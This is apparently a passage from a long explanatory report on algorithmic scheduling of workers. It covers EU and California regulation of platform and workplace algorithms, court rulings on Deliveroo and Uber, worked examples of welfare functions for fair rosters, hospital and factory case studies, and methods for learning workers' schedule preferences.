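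The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, had counted only three countries, not including Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They noted that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. The Czech Republic was further along, and in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main parts of its law to take effect in January 2027.

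The European Commission urged governments at the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delaying a whistleblower protection law.

The directive requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, but German food delivery riders employed by subcontractors may have a boss who can neither control nor explain the software that assigns their deliveries. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from Germany's upper house of parliament to make platforms employ their riders directly.

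### What courts and regulators have already decided

Platform workers had some of these rights before the directive. The GDPR lets people contest significant decisions that a company makes entirely by software, and ordinary discrimination law applies to algorithms too.

In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the system Deliveroo used to allocate shifts. Riders with the best records could book the coming week's shifts before everyone else. A rider's record got worse if she missed a shift or cancelled it late, even if she was ill or on strike. The court found this discriminatory because a rule that looked neutral put people at a disadvantage for exercising their right to strike. The software already made exceptions for accidents at work and faults in the app, so Deliveroo could have taken other reasons into account but chose to penalise all other absences equally.

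In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and Foodinho, which runs Glovo's Italian business, €2.6 million. It found that neither company had properly told riders how its systems worked, including the ones that assigned orders.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. It found that using software to assign rides and set fares could affect drivers significantly enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply. The companies had to explain the main factors in these decisions and the role each one played, and couldn't refuse just by calling them trade secrets. Uber said that people reviewed its decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

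The dispute continued after the ruling. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

### California's new laws mostly leave scheduling alone

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on technology at work on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises them:

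| Bill | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of an automated system |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs, relocations and closures must say when AI or automation caused the job losses |
| AB 1883 | Limits surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions or collects data from the nervous system |
| AB 1331 | Generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms |

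None of these California bills targets scheduling, though SB 947 comes closest. If an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss a worker, a person has to back up the decision with other evidence. Workers can also find out whether the employer used such a system and ask to see the data, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*.

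Fisher Phillips' *Employer guide to California's new workplace laws coming in 2026* explains that an earlier bill, SB 7, would have covered scheduling as well. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, and HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". His objection has some merit for rosters, since a shop might have to send staff a legal notice about a program that does little more than a spreadsheet.

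But leaving scheduling out creates a gap. Suppose software cuts a cashier from 30 hours a week to six. She may have to quit, yet SB 947 would help her only if the cut counted as discipline. An employer who wants to get rid of her can therefore avoid the bill's requirements by cutting her hours instead of firing her.

California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) describes SB 947's ban on systems that predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs, personality or emotional state. Read literally, the ban might also cover scheduling software that predicts which employees will be late or absent. The law does not apply until July 2027, so courts have not yet decided how broadly to read it.

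### Are shops and hospitals in Europe covered?

The EU has no equally detailed rules for ordinary workplaces. The European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 to propose some. Countries can already extend the directive's rules to other employers, but DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany had no plans to do so.

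The EU's AI Act will cover part of the gap. Its rules for "high-risk" recruitment and personnel systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to The Next Web's *EU employment law 2026 moved the burden of proof to you*. The high-risk category includes AI that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A system that gives the best shifts to the fastest cashiers would probably qualify. A conventional optimiser that uses only availability and job qualifications might not, even if its rosters are just as hard on workers.

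### What can a worker do with an explanation?

In the earlier dispatch example, Ben, who scored 8 and accepted 90 per cent of his offers, got a trip ahead of Ana, who scored 10 but accepted only half of hers. If Ana knew the formula, she could work out that she needed to accept more than 72 per cent of her offers to get trips like this one.

The directive doesn't clearly entitle her to that much. A platform might tell her that distance matters most, followed by her record of accepting offers. That is useful, but she still wouldn't know how much refusing the next bad trip would hurt her.

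Even disclosing the full formula may not help drivers as a group. Suppose Ana raises her acceptance rate to 75 per cent and her adjusted score rises to 7.5. Ben has read the same explanation and raises his rate to 95 per cent, which gives him 7.6, so he still gets the trip. Both drivers now take jobs they would rather have refused, and the platform has fewer refusals to deal with.

Explanations are more useful when the platform has made a mistake or broken the law. If the app recorded a refusal when Ana's phone lost its signal, or lowered her ranking because she was on strike, she can challenge that.

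Other problems are visible only across many workers. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Upwork who are available for work but gradually stop getting invitations from clients. One freelancer can't tell whether the ranking is unfair or business is slow. Binns and colleagues needed records from 258 drivers to investigate Uber's pay. The directive should make such research easier, because workers can have their data sent directly to a third party, and their representatives can ask for average hours and income. These rights may well achieve more than individual explanations.

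### Does human review change the outcome?

Some automated decisions are clearly wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. This suggests that appeals can correct many errors, but it doesn't show how many a human reviewer would have prevented. A better test of that would compare wrongful deactivations before and after a platform introduced proper reviews.

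The quality of a review depends heavily on how much time the reviewer has. Someone who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which might be enough to compare two photographs but not to call the driver and hear her side. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" and proper training, but sets no minimum time per case.

Review works better for account closures than for everyday scheduling. Losing an account can cost a courier months of income, so reversing the closure after two weeks still helps. But a courier who missed out on Friday's shifts has already lost that day's pay by the time the decision is reviewed. She can claim compensation only if the decision infringed her rights, and a lawful ranking may not infringe them even if it treats her badly.

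The main limit of this approach is that a reviewer can check only whether the software applied its rules correctly and whether those rules are legal. If the company has lawfully given a large weight to short delivery times and no weight to steady incomes, the reviewer will find that the software is working as intended.

### Cost and trade secrets

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. The Next Web warns that employers in Europe will need to record their reasons for a decision when they make it, and that companies operating in several countries will face slightly different versions of the platform rules.

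The cost of explanations depends mostly on how often workers ask for them. Suppose each one takes 20 minutes of staff time at €30 an hour, or €10. A platform with 10,000 couriers would pay €100,000 a year if each courier asked once a year, but €5.2 million if each asked every week. Software already records the offers, so it could draft the routine answers, but the platform would still need people whom workers could talk to.

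Platforms also have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. A rival could copy a matching formula that took years to develop, and drivers who knew exactly how it worked could cheat, for example by faking their location. But ETUC complains that companies already use the GDPR's protection for trade secrets to refuse requests for data, and expects the same exception to apply under the directive. Courts can order a platform to hand over confidential evidence, but this only helps workers who sue.

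The paper that Lyft staff wrote with Ekbatani and colleagues shows that a platform can explain a good deal about its system without giving competitors a working copy of it.

The exact weights are harder to publish, but employees' representatives can appoint an expert, who could examine the weights in confidence. The expert could test, for example, whether sick leave lowers a courier's ranking, and report the answer without revealing the formula. Self-employed couriers may be subject to the same ranking but have no right to such an expert.

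## How can one schedule serve people who want different things?

Employers often promise fair rosters without defining fairness. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* cites a review of 46 roster policies from health services. Every policy listed fairness as an aim, but none defined it. An optimiser needs a definition, even though a manager can write a roster without one.

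Economists use "utility" to mean a number that measures how good an outcome, such as a schedule, would be for a person. We assume for now that the system knows each worker's utility for every possible schedule. Utilities are hard to learn, partly because workers may have reasons to misreport them. But even a system that knew them perfectly would still need a way to combine them when workers disagree.

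### Four schedules for three workers

Suppose a shop has three workers, A, B and C, and four possible schedules for next week. A utility of 0 means a schedule is no better for a worker than not having the job, and 10 means it is the schedule she would have written herself.

| Schedule | Cost | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1,960 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 40 |
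| Q | $2,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
| R | $2,030 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 224 |
| S | $2,060 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |

A scheduler that minimises cost picks P, although R would make all three workers better off for $70 more.

A welfare function combines the workers' utilities into one score. The simplest one adds them up, which favours Q. Adding counts everybody's points equally and maximises the total benefit. A worker who didn't know whether she would be A, B or C could expect 6.7 points on average under Q, more than under any other schedule. But Q gives C only one point so that A and B, who would already do well under R, can do slightly better.

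The worst-off rule, also called maximin, ranks schedules by their lowest utility and picks S. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, traces it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequality is justified only as far as it helps those who have least. The rule protects C, but the others lose much more than C gains. Compared with R, C gets one more point under S, while A loses three and B loses two. The ranking also depends only on the lowest utility, so a fifth schedule with utilities of (5, 9, 9) would tie with S. Leximax, a refinement of the rule, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utility, then the third.

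The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the utilities, and R has the highest product. Multiplying makes percentage changes count. Moving from R to Q would raise A's utility by 25 per cent and B's by 29 per cent, but it would cut C's by 75 per cent, so the product would fall. *Operational Research* mentions a possible weakness of the rule, which is that a wider choice of schedules can leave somebody worse off. If the shop had only P, Q and S to choose from, S would have the highest product and C would get 5 points, but adding R to the options reduces C's points to 4.

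All three rules belong to one family. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe a measure called alpha fairness, which scores a schedule as

W = Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

where uᵢ is worker i's utility and α sets how much priority the badly off get. When α is 0, the formula is the plain sum. When α is 1, it would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the utilities takes its place, and that ranks schedules in the same order as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches the worst-off rule. In the shop, Q wins until α reaches about 0.2, R wins from there to about 5.3, and S wins above that. People could disagree a good deal about how much priority C deserves and still agree on R.

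Workers don't seem to use a single formula for fairness. In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three people in depth and then tested their findings with short written scenarios. Healthcare workers agreed that equality was the general standard for a fair schedule, but they wanted people to settle particular conflicts by negotiating whose need mattered more. A nurse might insist that everyone work the same number of Sundays and still give up her free Sunday so that a colleague can go to a wedding. An optimiser can make the same choice only if its utilities include how much the wedding matters.

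### Putting workers' welfare into the optimiser

A firm that has chosen a welfare function still has to combine it with the wage bill. One option is a hard constraint, such as a rule that no worker may fall below 4 points. Only R and S satisfy it, and the optimiser picks R because it is cheaper. A floor protects everyone however expensive that becomes, but utility above the floor doesn't affect the choice. If another schedule gave all three workers exactly 4 points for $2,029, the optimiser would choose it over R to save a dollar. If the firm set the floor at 6, none of the four schedules would qualify and the software would return no roster.

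A firm can instead put a price on utility and let the optimiser trade it against wages. The optimiser then minimises

cost − λ × (sum of utilities)

where λ is the value of one point in dollars. This has the same effect as a penalty for each point that workers lose. Q costs $40 more than P and adds nine points, so Q wins once λ is above 40/9, or about $4.44. At $4 a point, P scores 1,916 and Q scores 1,920, so the lower score belongs to P. At $5 they score 1,905 and 1,900, and the workers get Q.

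No value of λ makes the optimiser choose R, because R costs more than Q and has a lower sum of utilities. Replacing the sum with the lowest utility doesn't change this. The optimiser then chooses P, the cheapest schedule, until a point is worth $33.33, and S, the most equal one, above that. It never chooses the compromise between them. However carefully a manager adjusts a weight, the optimiser can therefore miss reasonable schedules.

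A cost ceiling avoids this problem. The firm sets a budget, and the optimiser finds the schedule with the highest welfare within it.

| Cost ceiling | Highest sum | Highest product | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,960 | P | P | P |
| $2,000 | Q | Q | P |
| $2,030 | Q | R | R |
| $2,060 | Q | R | S |

A ceiling is easier for an employer to accept than a price per point, because it limits how much fairness can cost in total. The drawback is that the optimiser will spend the whole budget on a trivial improvement if the budget can't buy a larger one.

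The City of Toronto's tool for care home nurses uses the same structure, with staffing in place of money. Nurses score each shift they could work on a scale from 1 to 3. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* explains that the software first finds the largest number of shifts it can fill, then picks the schedule with the highest total preference score among those that fill that many. In pilots at a 391-bed home, an average of more than 94 per cent of the shifts part-time nurses received were ones they had given the top score. This figure makes the tool look better than it is, since nurses had at first given most of their shifts the top score. In one group of five nurses, only 54 per cent of the shifts they received were top choices, because the software put filling shifts first.

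### Are C's points worth the same as A's?

The calculations so far treat one of C's points as equal to one of A's. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought this was a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A manager can observe that C prefers S to Q, and perhaps what she would give up to get S, but nothing C does shows that her dislike of Q is greater than A's pleasure in it.

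The scale a worker uses can change which schedule a rule picks. Suppose C had answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and nobody noticed, so that her numbers became 20, 10, 40 and 50 while her preferences stayed the same. The sum now favours S, because C's points outweigh everyone else's. The worst-off rule switches to Q, the schedule C likes least, because she no longer looks badly off. The Nash product still picks R, because multiplying one worker's numbers by ten multiplies every schedule's product by ten.

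That makes the product attractive to anyone who shares Arrow's doubts, but the result depends on where each worker's zero is set. Suppose C has no savings and little chance of finding other work, which makes every schedule five points better for her relative to losing the job. Her utilities are then 7, 6, 9 and 10. The product for Q is 10 × 9 × 6, or 540, while R scores 504. The rule now gives C her least favourite schedule because her alternatives are so bad. This makes sense as a prediction of how bargaining would turn out, since people with poor alternatives usually have to settle for less, but it is much less appealing as a definition of fairness.

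Another approach compares each worker's result with the best she could have had. Chen and Hooker describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their own maximum. With the original numbers, schedule R comes closest of the four, giving A 80 per cent of her best result, B 78 per cent and C 80 per cent. Multiplying all of C's numbers by the same positive amount wouldn't change these percentages, but adding the same amount to each of them would change hers.

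Arrow's critics reply that people routinely compare one another's welfare and need to do so to run a household. Few managers would hesitate to put a worker who would miss chemotherapy ahead of one who would prefer a later lunch. The economist Amartya Sen argued that ranking outcomes for a whole society may require information beyond each person's order of preference, including comparable measures of welfare. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum of utilities from ethical assumptions. In his account, whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much anyone knows about the people involved. If C has a two-hour journey home after the last train, that is a factual reason to give her late shifts more weight.

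Designers of scheduling systems mostly avoid this question by having everyone rate shifts on the same scale. In Toronto, a nurse who slightly prefers mornings and one who has no child care in the evenings can both score a morning shift 3 and an evening shift 1, and the software treats them alike. The shared scale is defensible because it stops the most insistent people from getting everything. But whoever designed the form made a decision about fairness, and it may hurt the person with fewer options.

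### How much does fairness cost?

The price of fairness is the efficiency lost by requiring a schedule to be fair, and it depends on what counts as efficiency. In the shop, S costs $100, or 5 per cent, more than P. The workers' total utility is 25 per cent lower under S than under Q, but only 5 per cent lower under R.

*The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (van Lieshout and van Rossum, 2025) studies a common kind of roster, in which duties repeat every week, as they do for train and bus crews. It shows that a fair roster, in which all workers rotate through the same duties, needs at most one more worker than a roster without rotation. Without rotation, the employer can cover every duty with as many workers as there are duties under way at the busiest time.

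Letting workers rotate through every duty may require an extra person. Suppose there are four weekly duties, each of which includes the rest that follows it. Two run from Monday to Thursday and from Thursday to Monday, and the other two run from Tuesday to Friday and from Friday to Tuesday. Two workers can cover all four, but each is stuck with the same pair, because whenever one finishes a duty, the other is in the middle of hers. With a third worker, everyone can wait a day or more between duties and move through all four in three weeks. Alternatively, the employer could move the Friday handover to Thursday. Both workers would then be free at the same moment and could swap, so two would be enough.

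The proof that one extra worker always suffices uses an imagined worker who, after each duty, takes the next one to start that she hasn't yet done, until she has done them all. If her tour takes four weeks, four workers can follow it a week apart and cover every duty. If the tour needed more than L + 1 workers, she would start some duty only after L full weeks had passed, so in each of those weeks she must have been busy with a different duty when this one began. Those L duties and this one would all overlap, which contradicts the definition of L.

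One extra worker is a 50 per cent increase for a crew of two but only 2.5 per cent for a crew of 40, so a large depot can't plausibly claim that rotation is unaffordable. Van Lieshout and van Rossum show that a looser standard, under which everyone does the same work only on average over the long run, never needs fewer people than strict rotation.

The theorem doesn't account for lost income. The amount of work stays the same, so if workers are paid by the hour and three people share the hours that two had before, each of the original two loses a third of her income. The theorem also assumes that all workers can do every duty and that they want equal work. If A likes nights and B dreads them, both would be happier with a trade than with the same number of nights each.

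### Making up for a bad week

Fairness can be cheaper if it doesn't have to hold every week. If A, B and C took turns in the place that is worth 1 point under Q, each would average 6.7 points over three weeks. That is more than anyone gets under S, and it would cost the shop $60 a week less than S. Rotation works only if all three value the places alike, which they may not if C is the only one with a child to collect. Someone with a good average can also have a week that does lasting damage, for instance if C can't pay her rent. A sensible system would combine rotation with a minimum score for each person every week.

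The software can keep a record of whose schedules have suited them poorly and give those people more weight next time. Suppose C got 1 point under Q last week. If the sum counts each of her points 1.5 times this week, Q scores 20.5 and R scores 21, so the software picks R. Any weight between 1.33 and 5 leads to R, and a higher one leads to S. Her weight falls again once she has caught up.

Hospitals have long done something like this. *A Component Based Heuristic Search method with Adaptive Perturbations* (2008) describes weekly rosters for wards of up to 30 nurses at a large British hospital. The hospital allowed just under 500 weekly patterns of day or night shifts, and a typical contract permitted 50 to 100 of them. For each nurse, every pattern had a score from 0 (perfect) to 100 (unacceptable), based on her preferences, the pattern's general appeal and the patterns she had worked recently.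 The score also reflected past weekends and refused requests, so that the same people didn't keep losing out.

A more explicit system of credit comes from particle physics, where scientists from dozens of institutions have to watch over a detector day and night. Large collaborations commonly let people sign up for shifts when booking opens, which favours whoever is awake and quick. Benslama (2026), in *Proposing, never assigning*, replaces the race with a calculation. An evening shift earns 1 point, a day shift 0.8 and a night shift 1.2. Each institution owes a share of all the points in a 12-week period, in proportion to its eligible members, and its quota is

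quota = share for this period + points still owed from earlier periods

Members rank the blocks of shifts they would take. The software repeatedly selects the institution that has filled the smallest share of its quota and gives it the highest-ranked choice that the rules allow. This is close to a worst-off rule, applied to institutions instead of workers. People can accept or decline the shifts they are offered, and a separate program checks that the allocation broke no rules.

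The running balance matters most for small groups. An institution with two members might owe 2.2 points a period, while the smallest block is worth 3.2. In the first period it takes one block and is 1 point ahead. That reduces its quota for the second period to 1.2, less than half a block, so it is assigned no block. In the third period it owes 3.4 points and takes another block. Although no single period looked fair, it has done 6.4 of the 6.6 points it owed over the three periods.

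Benslama tested the method on an invented collaboration of 48 institutions and 256 eligible members. The method filled 70 to 72 of the 72 places in each period, and average satisfaction was 84 to 95 per cent, on a scale where a first choice counts as 100 per cent and the third of five wishes as 60. After a year, the two-member institutions could still be 24 per cent away from their fair share. After 12 periods, or nearly three years, the gap was at most 7 per cent. No real collaboration has allocated a period this way, and real scientists may rank fewer shifts or decline more offers.

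Benslama tested a tie-breaking rule meant to spread nights, weekends and holidays more evenly between institutions, but it made no difference. Institutions whose members never asked for night shifts never got any, whatever the tie-break. A system that gives people only what they ask for can't share out work that nobody wants. A hospital can't leave a night shift empty, so it has to assign some people against their wishes, and credit for past bad shifts is most useful in deciding whom to assign.

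Seniority is the older way of deciding who goes first. Toronto's rules divide the part-time nurses in each group into four tiers, each with a minimum number of shifts per fortnight. In one group of nine, the minimum was eight shifts for the three most senior nurses, six for the next two, four for the two after that, and three for the last two. A nurse normally gets no shifts until everyone senior to her has reached their minimum. If there were 30 shifts and all nine nurses could work any of them, the top three would get eight each, the fourth would get six, and the other five would get none. Once everyone has their minimum, extra shifts go round one at a time, starting with the most senior nurse.

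When shifts are assigned by seniority, nobody has to compare how much each worker values a shift, and a manager can't easily reward friends. The Toronto tool prints a code to explain each shift that a nurse was available for but didn't get, which helped convince the city that the schedules followed the rules. Seniority also makes up for bad shifts, but over a career instead of a season. A junior nurse who gets few of the shifts she wants now will be near the front of the queue in ten years, if she stays. That does little for retail workers, because the chains Gallino and Apaolaza studied kept only about half their employees for a year.

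### Results from a factory and two hospitals

The car-parts system that Nasuta and colleagues built includes workers' preferences and a fairness term. For each assignment of a worker to a machine, it gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for how much she likes the job, her experience and how well she can bear the strain, which the team estimates from wearable sensors. The planner chooses a weight for each score. At the end, the system adds a fairness score of 1 − 4σ², where σ² is the variance of workers' average preference scores.

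This score measures only equality, so it can rank a worse schedule higher. With the shop's utilities divided by ten, P scores 0.94 for fairness and R scores 0.88, even though every worker prefers R. The system avoids this mistake by adding the average preference to the fairness score. With equal weights, R totals 1.52, S 1.50, P 1.30 and Q 1.02.

Ten industry experts rated the worker assignments 8.47 out of 10 on average. Changing the weights also shifted the assignments as intended. In a simple version of the system, putting all the weight outside the fairness term on preference gave an average preference score of 0.60 and an average experience score of 0.42. Favouring experience instead almost exactly reversed the two figures. The published results don't include the fairness scores. The ratings came from experts judging simulated plans, so they can't show whether workers would find the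 assignments fair.

A teaching hospital in Taiwan has gone further and used such a system on its wards. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares six months of managers' handwritten rosters with six months of rosters from an optimiser, for 156 nurses in eight departments. Staffing levels, rest periods, skills and a limit on consecutive shifts were hard constraints. Within those limits, the software minimised a weighted total in which an even workload had a weight of 0.30 and nurses' preferences 0.25.

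| | By hand | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on scheduling, per month | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| Shift preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Novices' share of night shifts | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Variation in workload between nurses | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Nurses' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Novices made up 26.9 per cent of the nurses, and their share of night shifts fell from 42.1 to 27.4 per cent, which is almost proportional. Shia and colleagues describe the gain in preferences as "leveling up", because all experience groups got more of the shifts they asked for. The change in night shifts can't be described that way, because the other nurses' share rose from 57.9 to 72.6 per cent.

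The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement. Some of the counts are also strange. Novices supposedly worked exactly 69 shifts in each of four unpopular categories before the change and exactly 49 in each afterwards, and the total of 164 night shifts in six months is implausibly low for eight hospital departments. The saving in managers' time is believable, since Toronto's managers also cut their time on most schedules from tens of hours to about 15 minutes, but the exact figures for fairness are much less reliable.

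Shia and colleagues' most useful result may come from rerunning the optimiser on the same six months with different weights.

| Main change to the weights | Variation in workload | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 84.6% |
| Even workload raised from 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.07 | 79.3% |
| Preferences raised from 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.12 | 89.1% |
| Efficient staffing raised from 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 74.8% |

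With the hospital's own weights, the system met 84.6 per cent of preferences in this comparison and 88.1 per cent in the main results, so small differences between rows may not mean much. But the pattern fits the shop example. Past a certain point, a more even workload means refusing more requests, and better mathematics can't remove that conflict. In interviews, 11 of 24 nurses described some tension when the system overrode a strong preference for the sake of fairness.

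According to *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025), nurses at the Japanese hospital found it easier to ask for leave after it adopted the system, because they no longer worried about making the head nurse redo the roster. But some wanted the system to avoid especially tiring sequences of shifts, and others wanted it to spread night shifts and consecutive days off more evenly. The model didn't include most of these preferences, so changing its existing weights wouldn't have helped.

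## How can a system learn what workers want, and will they tell it the truth?

So far, the shop's software has had an exact measure of how good each schedule would be for A, B and C. In practice, somebody has to ask them or guess from what they have done before. Economists call any method of finding out what people want, and how strongly, preference elicitation.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
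|---|---|---|
| Availability form | When a worker can work | Which of those times she would choose |
| Ranked wishes | The order of her choices | How much better one is than the next |
| Pairwise comparisons | How she trades one feature of a schedule for another | Combinations that the statistical model can't represent |
| Choice experiment | How much pay people would give up for a better schedule | What any one person wants |
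| Past swaps and refusals | What she did | What she would have done with more choice |

### Why availability forms overstate what workers can do

Most employers rely on availability forms. *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) interviewed shift workers and managers and found that these forms didn't cover preferences. Workers who never dealt with the manager who wrote the schedule had no way to pass on their preferences. Some managers gave better schedules to the few workers they knew personally.

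Even workers' answers about availability are unreliable, because many employers expect "open availability". Rutgers (2020) defines this as having to be available for more hours than one usually works to stay in good standing. Workers who don't comply may get fewer hours or less convenient shifts. In the 2018 survey behind *Hour Crisis*, a report on Los Angeles shops, 62 per cent of retail workers said their employer expected open availability. Among part-timers, most of whom wanted more hours, the share was 67 per cent.

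Suppose a cashier can comfortably work weekdays until five. If she says so, she gets 15 hours a week and earns $240 at $16 an hour. If she ticks every box on the availability form, she gets 25 hours and earns $400, but some of those hours fall on evenings and weekends, and she pays $70 for child care. She still ends up with $90 more, so she ticks every box.

Her form then gives the software no basis for treating Sunday evening as worse for her than Tuesday morning. It records what she will accept, given how the shop treats people who refuse. If the shop guaranteed her 25 hours either way, she would fill in the form differently, even with the same preferences. The data therefore reflect the employer's power before the optimiser starts. A worker who is hard to replace can safely list only the times she likes, so even a scheduler with a fair objective will tend to give the worst shifts to the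 people with the least bargaining power.

Parents have a particular reason to keep quiet about needing a flexible schedule. The National Women's Law Center (2025) cites a survey in which more than a third of working parents, and over half of single parents, said they had missed out on a promotion, raise or new job because of it.

### Rankings and comparisons

Asking workers to rank their wishes gives the software more information, but a ranking doesn't show how strong the wishes are. C would rank the shop's four schedules in the order S, R, P, Q whether Q was slightly worse than S or would force her to quit. Benslama measures satisfaction as if the steps between ranks were equal, but acknowledges that for some people they aren't equal. Workers also tend to rank shifts individually, although they care about combinations. For example, someone who doesn't mind one closing shift may object to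 four in a row.

Pairwise comparisons can show how workers trade one thing for another. Lee and colleagues built a web tool that showed 25 shift workers two possible schedules at a time and asked which they preferred. Each worker first chose the features that mattered to her, such as total hours or having weekends free, and then made about 28 comparisons. The tool used her answers to estimate a weight for each feature. It assumed that

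chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of X − score of Y)))

where a schedule's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Suppose each hour of work adds 0.1 to a worker's score and having to work weekends subtracts 2. Thirty hours including weekends then scores 1, and 24 hours on weekdays scores 2.4. The formula gives her an 80 per cent chance of choosing the weekday schedule. If she keeps choosing the other one, the estimated penalty for weekends falls.

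The workers wanted very different things. Almost every feature mattered most to at least one of them. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. Some workers also discovered preferences they hadn't noticed. One first said that total hours mattered most, but her choices showed that she cared more about working only on weekdays, and she agreed when she saw the result.

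But the models predicted workers' choices between schedules correctly only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same method reached 84 per cent when workers chose which of two colleagues should get a shift. Preferences about one's own schedule are probably harder to capture because they depend on combinations of features, which a simple sum can't represent. Fifteen of the 25 workers still preferred the learned weights to the ones they had stated themselves, which shows that the weights looked right to them but not that an optimiser could safely use them.

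The participants also had little reason to mislead the researchers, since their answers didn't affect their real shifts. An employer using the same tool couldn't assume this about its workers.

All these methods compare existing options. *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being* (Hsieh, Karger and colleagues, 2023) instead reports on workshops where gig workers, platform employees and local regulators or advocates discussed possible solutions and proposed their own. Workshops like these can't supply weights for an optimiser, but they can reveal options it is missing.

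### What is a better schedule worth in wages?

Economists often measure how much people want something by what they would give up to get it. Mas and Pallais (2017) did this in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* while recruiting for a real US call centre. They asked roughly 7,000 applicants to choose between two jobs, usually an ordinary Monday-to-Friday, nine-to-five job and one with a different arrangement. They randomly varied the difference in pay, up to $5 an hour. If half the applicants still choose the ordinary job when it pays $3 an hour less, the typical applicant values its schedule at about $3 an hour.

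| Alternative to the nine-to-five job | Average extra pay needed to accept it |
|---|---|
| Employer sets the schedule a week ahead, including evenings and weekends | $3.41 an hour |
| Hours may include evenings and weekends but stay the same every week | $3.42 an hour |
| Monday to Friday, noon to 8 pm | $2.39 an hour |
| Thursday to Monday, nine to five | $3.27 an hour |

Applicants would give up an average of 20 per cent of the average wage on offer to avoid an employer-set schedule, and almost 40 per cent would have refused a job with one even if it paid 25 per cent more. By contrast, they would give up only $0.48 an hour on average to set their own schedule. About 60 per cent placed no value on this, though the top quarter would give up at least a tenth of their pay for it.

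Applicants wanted just as much extra pay when the hours were the same every week, so they minded the evenings and weekends rather than the short notice. This need not contradict the evidence that unstable schedules harm workers, because the job on offer guaranteed 40 hours a week and a week's notice. Nobody faced cancelled shifts, on-call work or a sudden fall in income. The experiment is therefore little help in estimating what workers would pay to avoid those things, which are among the main targets of fair workweek laws.

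It does help set penalties for an optimiser. A premium of $3.27 over 40 hours is about $131 a week. The Thursday-to-Monday job moves only two days to the weekend, so the average applicant would want roughly $65 extra for each weekend shift. A $10 penalty for a weekend shift is probably too low to reflect how much most people dislike working one.

Some people don't read the questions. Mas and Pallais showed some applicants a job whose description said it was unavailable and told them to choose the other one, and 13 per cent chose the unavailable job anyway. People choosing at random would make this mistake half the time, so about a quarter of applicants weren't paying attention. The researchers could correct for this because their sample was large. If 80 per cent of applicants choose a job and 14.5 per cent make the wrong choice through inattention, the share of attentive applicants who prefer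 it is (80 − 14.5) / (100 − 29), or about 92 per cent. A system learning one cashier's preferences from 28 answers can't correct for her inattention nearly as well.

The results extend beyond call-centre applicants. In a nationally representative survey, people would give up an average of 29 per cent of their pay to avoid an employer-set schedule. Those who already had irregular schedules would give up almost as much as everyone else (27 per cent compared with 31), which counts against the claim that people in such jobs are mostly those who don't mind the schedules.

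Workers' preferences vary a great deal, however. In *The Shift Premium*, Desiere and Walter (2023) offered night and shift workers a choice between a daytime job at €15 an hour and shift work at between €12 and €20. The workers wanted substantial extra pay for shift work, especially for nights and rotating shifts, but the amount differed widely from person to person. A manager also can't learn from the call-centre experiment which of her own staff mind Sundays, because each applicant made only one choice.

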